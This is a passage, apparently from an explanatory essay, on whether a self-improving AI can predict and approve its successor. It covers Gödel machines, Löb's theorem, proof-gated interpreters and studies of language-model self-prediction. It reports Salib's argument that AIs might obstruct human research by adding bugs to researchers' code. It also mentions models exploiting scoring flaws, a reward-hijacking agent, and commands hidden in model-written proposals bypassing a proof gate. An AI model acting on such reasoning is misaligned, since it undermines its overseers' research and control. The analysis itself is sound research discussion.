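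According to Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in 2021, using the example of a system that hurts people if some arbitrary computation halts. They concluded that no single algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator either, but engineers still build reliable calculators. They remain worried about highly intelligent systems, because such systems can probably run any program, and they hold that the builders must show that a design is safe.

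A builder can sometimes prove limits on a system's behavior by restricting its design. Suppose every command from a system passes through a final filter that replaces anything outside a list of ten commands with "do nothing". The system cannot issue an eleventh command, however complicated the rest of it is, and the proof requires only the filter's code. It is harder to determine whether those ten commands are harmless in the real world.

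Such restrictions can also cover systems that modify themselves. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that each self-modification carry a proof, which would make it possible to prove properties of the whole system. Löb's theorem separately limits what an agent can prove about the soundness of its successor's reasoning.

### Forecasting one's own choice

White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* discusses an argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that people cannot predict a choice while they are deliberating about it. Suppose you are deciding whether to get up, and you judge that you will probably stay in bed. If you got up because of this prediction, you would make it false and lose your reason for getting up. The prediction doesn't give you a reason to stay in bed either, because you can still overturn it.

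*Embedded Agency* explains another difficulty, which comes from probability theory. The probability of a good result given an action is P(action and good result) / P(action). If an agent is certain that it will not take the action, this is 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent cannot compare its options in the usual way.

White accepts the argument about staying in bed, but only for the choice being considered. Someone who expects to say something cruel to their mother on the telephone may reasonably take that into account when deciding whether to call. A seed AI deciding whether to install a successor is in a similar position, because the successor will make its choices later. Forecasts of those choices are legitimate evidence, if the seed AI can obtain them.

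The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle requires you to trust your later beliefs. If P₀ is your probability today and P₁ is your probability tomorrow, then P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) should equal x. For example, if you are waiting for a test result and think your confidence in A tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, your confidence today should be the average, 0.6. You can rely on tomorrow's opinion without knowing what it will be, much as a designer can rely on a successor without knowing what it will choose.

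The reflection principle fails if the later self has forgotten something, taken drugs or acquired a prejudice. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) therefore applies it only when the person judges the change favourable. For unfavourable changes, Spohn adds a reversed version, in which the later self should defer to the earlier one. A seed AI would still need grounds for judging a change favourable. Spohn also restricts both versions to empirical claims, leaving out mathematics and logic. A successor's advantage might come largely from drawing more conclusions from the same data, which is closer to the cases he leaves out.

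### How well language models predict their own behaviour

Predicting itself should be easier for a language model than predicting a successor, because there is no gap in capability. Even so, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have special self-knowledge as mixed.

In some of the favourable evidence, models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rival explanation, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) likewise notes that differences between two models could produce a self-prediction advantage without introspection.

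Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested nine language models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning. They measured how often the models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure or exploiting flaws in a scoring system. They then compared several ways of forecasting how these rates would vary between situations. A correlation of 1 between the forecast and measured rates would mean the forecasts followed the variation perfectly, and 0 would mean they did not follow it at all.

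| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, with its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
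| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem to have relied on a general picture of AI assistants. They also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. The best forecasts came from other models' behaviour, which suggests that developers could learn something about a new model from older ones. But that method had a correlation of −0.09 on one evaluation of whether agents follow a policy, where behaviour differed greatly between models.

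Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at some narrow self-predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The same parameters produce both the forecast and the behaviour, so training one can alter the other even if the model never reads a forecast and defies it. The study is limited because the models saw only the opening state of long tasks, and the researchers could not rule out that some models recognised the tests.

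*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with narrower questions. For example, the researchers asked models to name a particular word of a reply before writing it. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models did. The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning step by step, what it would choose after such reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were.

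That result may not depend on self-knowledge, because asking GPT-5.2 for a prediction may just have produced a better answer to the dilemma. In a different model, the request for a prediction spread attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, and Naphade and colleagues conjecture that this leads to a more careful analysis.

The two studies are also about different things. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation that produces a reply may contain information about a property of that reply, whereas no single computation contains a rate across many situations. A seed AI would need to know how its successor behaves across many situations, and the models did poorly on questions of that kind.

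*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that could not estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances, but could find out by asking a copy of themselves the altered question. A seed AI could use this method to learn a successor's choices only by running the successor.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) trained models to read one record of another model's reasoning and forecast its behaviour on new inputs in a single pass. The forecasters performed well only when they started as copies of the model whose behaviour they were forecasting. The method can reduce the compute needed for prediction, but the successor has to exist first.

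### Would an AI refuse to build a successor?

An AI that cannot tell what its successor will want has a reason not to build one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that more capable AIs threaten the AIs that create them for the same reasons that they threaten people. His argument requires the AI to be unsure of its successor's goals as well as its particular choices, since Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its particular choices either and ran the program anyway.

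In Salib's example, people reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward function. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. By the first AI's standard, this is a failure, even though the successor makes more paper clips. The first AI cannot simply copy its goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

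Experiments have produced similar mismatches between rewards and learned goals. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

Salib expects AIs to become able first to recognise the danger of a misaligned successor, then to build a successor, and only later to give it the right goals. Recognising the danger seems to require only some of the abilities that self-improvement requires, and there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build a capable system with particular goals. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time around human level, at least if the AIs get to decide. They might even cooperate to hold back human researchers, for example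 by adding bugs to the researchers' code.

Critics reply that an AI could improve itself without changing its goals, by using faster processors, better tools or more copies of itself. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, though he thinks a very large increase in speed could create new priorities. Copies could become rivals if each valued only the metal it bent itself. One suggested remedy is to delete each copy after it finishes a task.

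Another reply is that a simple goal may be easier for an AI to pass on than complicated human values. If so, Salib's argument might apply most strongly to the AIs that people have least reason to fear. But it is unclear whether a simpler goal would be much easier to transfer.

An AI might also risk building a successor because it expects a replacement built by people to be worse. Salib notes that people will probably stop running old models once they have better ones. He sees this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason for an AI to build a successor quickly. Suppose an AI expects a model built by people to achieve 5 per cent of what it values, and its own successor to achieve 30 per cent. If it cannot stop people from building their model, building its own successor is the better choice.

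The argument also assumes that the AI understands its own goals and has some control over whether it helps build a successor. People could use a narrower system with no model of its goals to design better AIs, and such a system would have no reason to refuse. Salib excludes these tools from his argument, but he considers them a serious danger.

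## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, described it in *Gödel Machines* (2003). If the prediction claim is right, a seed AI must approve its successor on general grounds, and this design is one way to do that.

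### The parts of the machine

The initial software has two parts, a solver and a proof searcher, which share the processor. The solver deals with the outside world. It can be any ordinary program and need not be very good. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it would be useful. The new program may replace the solver, the proof searcher or both.

The proofs start from six kinds of axiom. The examples show what they might look like at the water company.

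| Subject of the axioms | What they state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the computer's memory | The instruction counter goes up by one unless there is a jump |
| Rewards and costs | How much each input, action and instruction adds or subtracts | A mended leak adds 1 |
| Environment | How inputs can depend on earlier outputs | A crew can drive between any two streets within an hour |
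| Uncertainty | The usual rules of probability, arithmetic and text strings | The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values |
| Initial state | What the memory contains at the start, including the software | The seventh bit is 0 |
| Utility | The quantity to maximise | The expected number of leaks mended from now on |

The software can contain a full description of itself, as program D did. The searcher can extend a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule to earlier lines, or recording what part of the memory held at a stated time. It therefore cannot add an invalid step, so the machine needs no separate proof checker.

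Before a rewrite can run, the searcher must prove a statement that Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

Here u is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's life. Once the searcher has a proof, a short routine checks that t₁ has not passed and then hands control to the new program. If t₁ has passed, the machine doesn't switch, because the proof applies only to that moment.

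### One rewrite in numbers

Suppose the water company's Gödel machine has 1,000 days left to run. The proof searcher uses so much of the processor that the solver finds only mediocre schedules, and the crews mend six leaks a day. The searcher then finds a rewrite that would delete the searcher and give the solver the whole processor. The crews would then mend eight leaks a day, or 8,000 in all.

A machine that did not switch would go on searching, so 6,000 is the wrong figure to compare this with. Suppose the axioms imply that 200 more days of search have a one in four chance of producing a program that mends nine leaks a day. If the search fails, the machine will install the present rewrite on day 200. The last column shows what would change if the search took only 40 days.

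| Choice | Search takes 200 days | Search takes 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Switch now | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Keep searching, and succeed | 200 × 6 + 800 × 9 = 8,400 | 40 × 6 + 960 × 9 = 8,880 |
| Keep searching, and fail | 200 × 6 + 800 × 8 = 7,600 | 40 × 6 + 960 × 8 = 7,920 |
| Keep searching, expected total | 7,800 | 8,160 |

With a 200-day search, the target theorem is true, and the machine will switch if it can prove the theorem. With a 40-day search, the theorem is false, and the machine should wait. These totals already include the loss from searching, which is the two leaks a day that the crews leave unmended in the meantime.

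The machine only has to prove which total is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to install. It may be easy to prove that this rewrite is worthwhile without knowing how much it would help.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that starting the new program has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This follows because the option not to switch already includes everything the searcher might find later. A rewrite that beats not switching therefore beats waiting for any of those alternatives.

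The theorem compares the rewrite only with what this particular machine would find if it kept searching, not with the best possible program. A machine with a very slow searcher could therefore be right to install a mediocre rewrite.

The guarantee extends to later rewrites, because the utility of switching depends on everything the new program will do, including any changes it makes to itself. Schmidhuber gives this answer to people who ask what stops the second change from being destructive. Covering later rewrites also makes the first proof harder, because Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle if the new program acts on proofs too.

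The theorem applies to any utility function that can be written as a formula, and it assumes that the formal system is consistent. For the rewrite to help in the real world, the axioms must also be true, just as the autopilot's altitude sensor must be accurate. If crews sometimes needed two hours for a drive listed in the axioms as taking one hour, a valid proof could lead the machine to install a worse program.

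Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine would allow for faulty hardware and prove only that statements hold with a certain probability. This helps with errors whose frequency the designers know. But those frequencies would also be axioms, and they could be wrong.

### Approval in time, but for which preferences?

The design avoids the problem of testing too late, because the machine must find a proof before the successor runs. The proof can also cover options that no tested version had, as long as the axioms describe them.

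The optimality theorem does not show whether the developers chose the right utility function. If they wrote function B (reports closed) when they meant function A (leaks mended), the theorem would still hold, but the machine could prove that marking all 40 reports as closed would raise its utility, and install a program that does so.

A Gödel machine can replace its utility function, but only if it first proves that the replacement is better according to the current one. Schmidhuber points this out in reply to the worry that the machine might adopt a "bogus" function that promises huge rewards. Like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, the machine would also preserve a mistaken function.

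Schmidhuber's standard utility function adds up the reward signals the machine receives as inputs. He accepts that in some environments the machine would get the most reward by endlessly repeating one action that stimulates its "pleasure center", and that it might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting, but any machine that could take control of its own reward signal might be in one. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated this problem with the diamond-seeking agent. Schmidhuber's framework also permits utility functions that refer directly to the environment, if someone can write them down.

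Programmers can at least read a Gödel machine's utility function, but to notice a mistake they have to know what they want it to contain. Kumar (2017), in slides on formal methods and AI, considered proofs about AI systems premature because it was still unclear what the proofs should establish.

### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Trying all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof sought. Schmidhuber's searcher instead runs short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time proportional to a probability P assigned in advance. If there are K possible instructions, a program of l instructions might have P = K⁻ˡ. If a program produces the proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most roughly f/P steps.

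For any given program, 1/P is a constant, so the search time grows no faster than f as the problems get harder. But the constant can be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions has P = 10⁻²⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps, the search could take about 10²³ steps, or roughly 3,000 years at 10¹² steps a second. An early rewrite that sped up the searcher would shorten later searches, but the machine would have to find that rewrite with the original, slow searcher.

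Yampolskiy therefore describes this kind of search as optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, writes in notes on the design that assuming the searcher can compute expected utility "almost feels like cheating". That is slightly unfair, since the searcher only has to prove which of two utilities is larger. But the proof still has to cover the rest of the machine's lifetime, in an environment about which the machine has only partial information.

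Small rewrites may be easier to justify. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that needs food at 8 pm, when its fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to find the best route, but it may be able to prove that setting off now is no worse than staying at home. For such cases he offers a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which allows any rewrite that the machine can prove is no worse than not rewriting.

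Some improvements have no proof in the machine's formal system, so the machine has to ignore them. Moser and colleagues prove a related limit for gates. Missing these improvements doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt a program because they have measured that it is faster, without proving it. Schmidhuber's earlier self-modifying learners worked similarly, keeping changes that had been followed by faster gains in reward and undoing the rest.

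### Attempts to build one

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) addressed the practical side. Two years later, Bas Steunebrink, then a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described the state of the work in an interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013). He had built Sleight, a system in which a running program can inspect and change its own code, its variables and the record of which functions it is currently running. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program could interrupt itself to do this about 50 million times a second. It could cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine that ran it.

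Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but the Gödel machine itself was still "ongoing work". He was trying to describe the system's rules of operation inside a program that the system was running, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also wondered how well existing theorem provers would work, because they usually reason about something that doesn't change, while a Gödel machine's prover would have to reason about running code that included the prover itself.

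He was also helping to build AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program, and he thought people might have to supervise, test and correct such systems much as they bring up children. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. The later Darwin Gödel Machine tests candidate rewrites instead of requiring proofs. The 2026 paper *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* proposes a compromise in which each new capability must pass tests that the developers specified beforehand. Only the safety-critical core also needs a machine-checked proof, which covers a model of that core.

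### Proof-checked changes to an interpreter

In an invited paper for the 2026 Symposium on Logic in Computer Science (LICS), Amin sets a weaker requirement than the Gödel machine's. A change must leave certain existing behaviour intact, but it doesn't have to be an improvement. This is much easier to prove, because the proof doesn't have to predict the environment.

The main example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Level 1 runs the user's program at level 0, level 2 runs level 1, and so on. A program can reach up one level and overwrite the rule for applying a function to its arguments. In *lean-green*, code that Amin publishes under the username namin, a malicious change with no gate to block it makes the rule always return the same constant, so 1 + 2 evaluates to 0.

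Amin's gate accepts a change only with a proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that every call that worked under the original rule still gives the same result. The kernel of Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies the proof. A person, a language model or a search procedure can propose the change, because acceptance depends only on the proof.

One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, the product of the three numbers, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate rejects a change that doubles every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then evaluate to 6.

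The interpreter therefore remains a conservative extension of the original, however many approved changes accumulate. In *lean-emerald*, a shorter version of the code by namin, Lean has checked a proof of this for every state that approved changes can produce. Another theorem there shows that a whole program gives the same value on the changed interpreter if it ran successfully on the original and does not itself modify the tower.

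However, a conservative extension can do anything in cases the original could not handle, so a change that made (2 3 4) evaluate to 25 would also qualify. For a seed AI, those cases would include the new options that make tests of an early version uninformative, so this guarantee would cover old behaviour but not how a successor uses its new abilities.

The system may also modify the gate, but only through the gate one level up. Each gate follows a policy stored at the level above, and changing that policy also needs approval. The Lean kernel stays outside this tower of gates, and everyone has to trust it. In a Gödel machine, by contrast, a rewrite may replace the proof searcher itself.

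An attacker can target a policy that can change. In *lean-green*, an attacker could use a proposed change to try to install a weaker policy while the interpreter was still evaluating that change. Amin blocked this by fixing the policy before evaluation begins. In that version, the main theorem still covers only the first replacement of the policy, and no theorem covers the program that runs the whole procedure. Also, when a language model writes the proposals, Lean processes its text before the gate checks the change, so a malicious command hidden in the text could take effect without any proof.

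## Löb's theorem: why a proof-based agent cannot fully trust its equal

A program that acts only on proofs has difficulty approving another program that works the same way. It can check the other program's code and confirm that it will act only after proving that the action is good. But if both programs use the same formal system, the first cannot prove from this that the actions will be good. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, who published the underlying theorem in 1955.

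LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes tiling as a repeating pattern in which each agent creates a similar or slightly better version of itself. For the pattern to continue, each agent needs grounds for approving the next one. Vinge's principle makes this hard when the next agent is more capable, but the Löbian obstacle arises even when the next agent is an exact copy.

When he announced the draft, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted something like proof for this purpose. If each self-modification had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the system's goals, the chance of at least one such failure over 10,000 modifications would be about 63 per cent. Proofs do not accumulate risk in this way, because if the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, however many proofs the system uses. Yudkowsky thought proof might suit certain early modifications, which take place inside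 the highly predictable environment of a computer chip.

### A parent, a child and two registers

In the draft's model, a parent agent considers building a child agent. For example, the parent might want two registers, small pieces of memory that hold one number each, to contain numbers with sum 8 and product 12. Leaving the registers untouched does no harm. The child may write a pair of numbers only after proving that writing them meets the goal.

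The answer is 2 and 6, and the parent could easily find it. But under Vinge's principle, the parent has to approve the child without working out which numbers it will write.

Let T be the formal system that both agents use, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), and let Good(x, y) mean "writing x and y meets the goal". The parent's argument for building the child would go as follows.

| Line | Statement | Grounds | Can the parent prove it? |
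|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For all x and y, if the child writes x and y, it has a proof of Good(x, y) | The child's code | Yes |
| 2 | The child's proofs are proofs in T | The child's code | Yes |
| 3 | For all x and y, if T proves Good(x, y), then Good(x, y) is true | The soundness of T | **No: this step fails** |
| 4 | For all x and y, if the child writes x and y, the goal is met | Lines 1 to 3 | Only with line 3 |
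| 5 | If the child writes nothing, no harm results | The description of the registers | Yes |
| 6 | Building the child meets the goal or does no harm | Lines 4 and 5 | Only with line 3 |

Line 5 is there because the parent may not know whether the child will ever find a proof. It makes the standard for approval very low, since a child that never wrote anything would pass. By this argument, a child that acts on proofs in T still fails to meet that standard.

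The parent is missing the step from "the child proved that this action is good" to "this action is good". People take that step whenever they rely on a mathematician's proof without reading it. Soares explains in his *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* that the parent cannot do the same, because T does not let it infer, in general, that a statement is true from the fact that T proves it.

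### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem grew out of a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Gödel's incompleteness theorems inspired the question. Henkin asked whether a sentence is provable if it is equivalent to the claim that it is provable. Löb showed that it is, and his method established a more general result.

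The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves the statement φ. The formula □φ, written in T's own language, means "T has a proof of φ". T can express this because proofs can be encoded as numbers.

Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true", then T proves φ. The theorem holds for Peano arithmetic and for formal systems that extend it.

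Conversely, if T proves φ, it also proves "if φ is provable, then φ", because a conditional follows from its conclusion. T therefore proves this conditional for exactly the statements it already proves, where this kind of trust is unnecessary.

### The proof

The proof relies on three facts about □:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce the calculation.
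- T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ. Someone who has a proof of "if φ, then ψ" and a proof of φ can join them to get a proof of ψ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact again, but now T itself can carry out the reasoning.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. A sentence can refer to its own encoding, just as program D could contain a description of its own code. For any φ, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

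| Step | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ" | Construction of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | One direction of step 1 is provable | First fact |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | If L is provable, so is "if L is provable, then φ" | Second fact |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | If L is provable, and "L is provable" is provable too, then φ is provable | Second fact |
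| 5 | □L → □□L | If L is provable, then "L is provable" is provable | Third fact |
| 6 | □L → □φ | If L is provable, so is φ | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | If φ is provable, φ is true | Assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | If L is provable, φ is true | Steps 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | L is true, because step 8 is equivalent to L | Steps 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □L | L is provable | First fact |
| 11 | φ | φ is true | Steps 8 and 10 |

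Steps 1 to 6 hold for every φ, true or false. Only step 7 is an assumption, and once T has it, T can prove φ without any other evidence.

This explains why line 3 fails, even for simple arithmetic. Line 3 covers every pair of numbers, including 3 and 4. If T proved "if T proves Good(3, 4), then Good(3, 4)", then by Löb's theorem T would prove Good(3, 4). But T also proves that 3 + 4 is 7, so it would contradict itself. A system that contradicts itself proves every statement, and a child that used it could write any numbers.

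The parent can't fix this by adding line 3 to the shared system as an axiom. If the new axiom covers proofs in the enlarged system, that system is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. If the axiom covers only proofs in the old system, the parent still has no grounds for approving a child that uses the enlarged one.

The *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* describes a less direct rule that also fails. The rule allows an action if it is safe, or if T proves that the action is allowed. This definition gives □Allowed(a) → Allowed(a) for every action a. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Allowed(a) for every action, including writing 3 and 4. Because the rule has the same structure as Henkin's sentence, it approves every action without any proof of safety, although a designer might expect any such series of proofs to end in one.

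### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

No consistent formal system of this strength can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it follows from Löb's theorem when φ is a contradiction (⊥), such as "0 = 1".

Patrick LaVictoire's primer *An Introduction to Löb’s Theorem in MIRI Research* uses the fact that "not A" is logically equivalent to "if A, then ⊥". So "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 were provable, then 2 + 2 would equal 5". The derivation is short:

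1. Suppose T proves that it is consistent: T ⊢ ¬□⊥.
2. This is equivalent to T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥.
3. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ ⊥.

A system that proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent.

Soundness implies consistency, so T cannot prove that it is sound either. The parent cannot avoid this limit by trusting T only about registers, because Löb's theorem applies to each statement separately.

If T is Peano arithmetic, line 3 is true, and nearly all mathematicians would accept it. The parent's difficulty is that line 3 has no proof in T, not that the child's proofs are in doubt.

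The register problem also has an easy solution. The parent could build a child that adds and multiplies the two numbers and writes them only if the results are 8 and 12. T can prove that these calculations are reliable, so the parent would not need to trust T's proofs in general. But this works only when the child can check an action by a finite calculation. If the goal were that two valves should never be open at the same time, the child could not check every future moment individually. It would need a general proof, and the parent would need a reason to rely on that proof.

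### A chain of trust that runs out

A parent can approve a child that uses a weaker formal system. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ, including statements about an unspecified number. It avoids the contradiction because its new axioms cover proofs in PA but not proofs in PA+1. PA+2 adds the corresponding axioms about PA+1, and PA+3 adds those about PA+2.

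| Agent | Layers of trust | System it uses | Strongest system in this series that its child may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | PA+3 | PA+2 |
| Second | 2 | PA+2 | PA+1 |
| Third | 1 | PA+1 | PA |
| Fourth | 0 | PA | None |

The first agent does not have to check its grandchildren separately. Building a grandchild is one of the child's actions, so the child will do it only after proving in PA+2 that it is good, and the first agent accepts proofs in PA+2. The fourth agent cannot approve a child that uses even Peano arithmetic, and could at best approve one that uses something weaker.

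An agent cannot solve this by choosing a child with a stronger proof system. Every proof in PA is also a proof in PA+1, so an agent using PA that trusted all proofs in PA+1 would also have to trust all proofs in PA.

A reader commented on the draft that two systems may also be incomparable. For example, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in a system that is neither stronger nor weaker than it. But two agents still cannot use such a pair of systems to vouch for each other. Suppose an agent using system A trusts all proofs in system B, and B proves that A is consistent. The agent can check B's proof and conclude that A is consistent. It has then proved A's consistency within A, so A must be inconsistent.

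Starting with more layers would only delay the problem. An agent with PA+1,000,000 could begin a chain of a million approvals, but at one rewrite a second, they would run out in less than twelve days. The last agent would then reject even an exact copy of itself. Soares compares the supply of trust to a telomere, the end section of a chromosome, which shortens as cells divide.

The successors also lose mathematical strength. Soares's example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones. The hydra eventually dies whatever strategy the player follows. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but it cannot prove a single statement covering all heights. PA+1 can, because it proves that PA has a proof for each height, and its extra axioms let it conclude that the hydra dies at every height. An agent with PA+1 can therefore settle a question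 that its approved successor cannot, although self-improvement is meant to produce more capable successors.

#### Why infinitely many layers do not help

Mathematicians use ordinals to continue counting beyond the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The system PA+ω includes the axioms of PA+n for every finite n.

An agent that uses PA+ω can approve a child with PA+5 or PA+1,000,000, but it cannot approve one with PA+ω, because that child would be its equal. It has to choose a child with a finite number of layers, and each later generation then has fewer layers until none remain, as before. Starting with PA+(ω + 2) would add only two approvals before the agents faced the same choice.

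Larger ordinals have the same limitation because the ordinals are well-ordered, which means that every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. One such sequence is ω + 2, ω + 1, ω, 1,000,000, 999,999 and so on down to 0. A sequence from ω can have any finite length, because the agent may choose any finite number for the next step.

### What a solution has to achieve

Soares's account of the draft includes four requirements for a solution, one of which is that trust must not fall below a fixed baseline, however many successors follow. This requirement rules out all the chains above. It allows agents to use different systems, as long as later agents can still rely on some minimum body of mathematics.

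Vinge's principle is another requirement. The parent may establish that the child moves its motors only after receiving a valid proof, but may not depend on simulating the child's exact action. A parent could avoid Löb's theorem by solving the register problem itself and then approving a child that writes 2 and 6, but only by doing all the child's work.

The tiling requirement is that an agent should be able to approve agents similar to itself. One participant in the discussion below the draft's announcement gave a practical reason. A self-improving system may benefit from many small changes, and each should require it to reconsider only a small part of its earlier verification. If every change forced the system to adopt different mathematics or goals, it would have far less freedom to improve.

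Finally, the naturalistic principle requires agents to regard themselves as part of the world. A parent should therefore treat its child as a physical system and approve it because of the consequences of its outputs. If the parent has good reason to trust any machine that works in a certain way, it should also be able to trust a child that works that way. A special rule that an agent may always trust its own descendants would not be enough.

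LaVictoire explained that so many MIRI papers cite Löb's theorem because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. MIRI quoted this explanation when it released his primer in 2015.

A later paper, *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, studies agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, simple designs either cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites, which is the Löbian obstacle, or reason incorrectly and may put off an important task forever. A repair therefore has to let an agent trust its future versions more without letting it prove false statements.

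### What the authors claimed

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that this difficulty will block AI. The discussion below the announcement also rejects the idea that their formalism would suit an actual AI, or that a realistic system would be a larger version of it with probabilities added. In the announcement, Yudkowsky described the paper as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and warned that the unreviewed draft might contain mathematical errors.

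Yudkowsky justified the work by comparing it to chess. A program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. Knowing this is a long way from building Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't explain even the unlimited version would be confused about chess itself. Yudkowsky thought anyone who couldn't solve the paper's simple problems must likewise be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI, though he admitted the comparison might not hold. One commenter considered his conclusion too strong, and researchers also disagree about whether real systems need proofs.

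The wiki page *Löb's Theorem* tentatively dates MIRI's main work on the obstacle to between 2011 and 2016, and says the subject became much less important at MIRI after the invention of a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

### Consequences for prediction and testing

According to the prediction claim, a seed AI must rely on general grounds to approve a more capable successor. Löb's theorem limits which grounds a proof-based agent can use. The agent may correctly prove that its successor acts only on valid proofs, but this is not enough to prove that the successor will act well. This limit applies even if the successor has no new abilities, so the theorem does not support the steps that lead to the claim's conclusion.

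The limitation can affect even a Gödel machine's most ordinary rewrites, such as Schmidhuber's example of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. To show that this rewrite increases utility, the machine may have to show that acting on the searcher's proofs will do good. It cannot derive that simply from the proofs' validity in its own system. Amin's tower of interpreters avoids the problem because none of its levels has to prove that the Lean kernel, which checks the proofs, is sound.

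Even an agent that never builds a successor depends on its own later decisions. One participant in the discussion illustrated the obstacle with an agent that can kill itself in exchange for $10. The agent can prove that it would gain the money. If it cannot prove that its future actions would achieve anything, it has no proof that it would lose something more valuable by dying.

A parent could also keep control and require the child to submit a proof before every action. The parent would check the proof, reach the same conclusion and carry out the action itself. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the parent does not have to trust proofs it has never seen. However, the child would then be only an adviser, and the parent would have to keep running to approve every decision.

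The Löbian obstacle has little direct bearing on the testing claim. If the water company's program had function B (reports closed), a perfect solution to the obstacle would only help it build successors with the same function.

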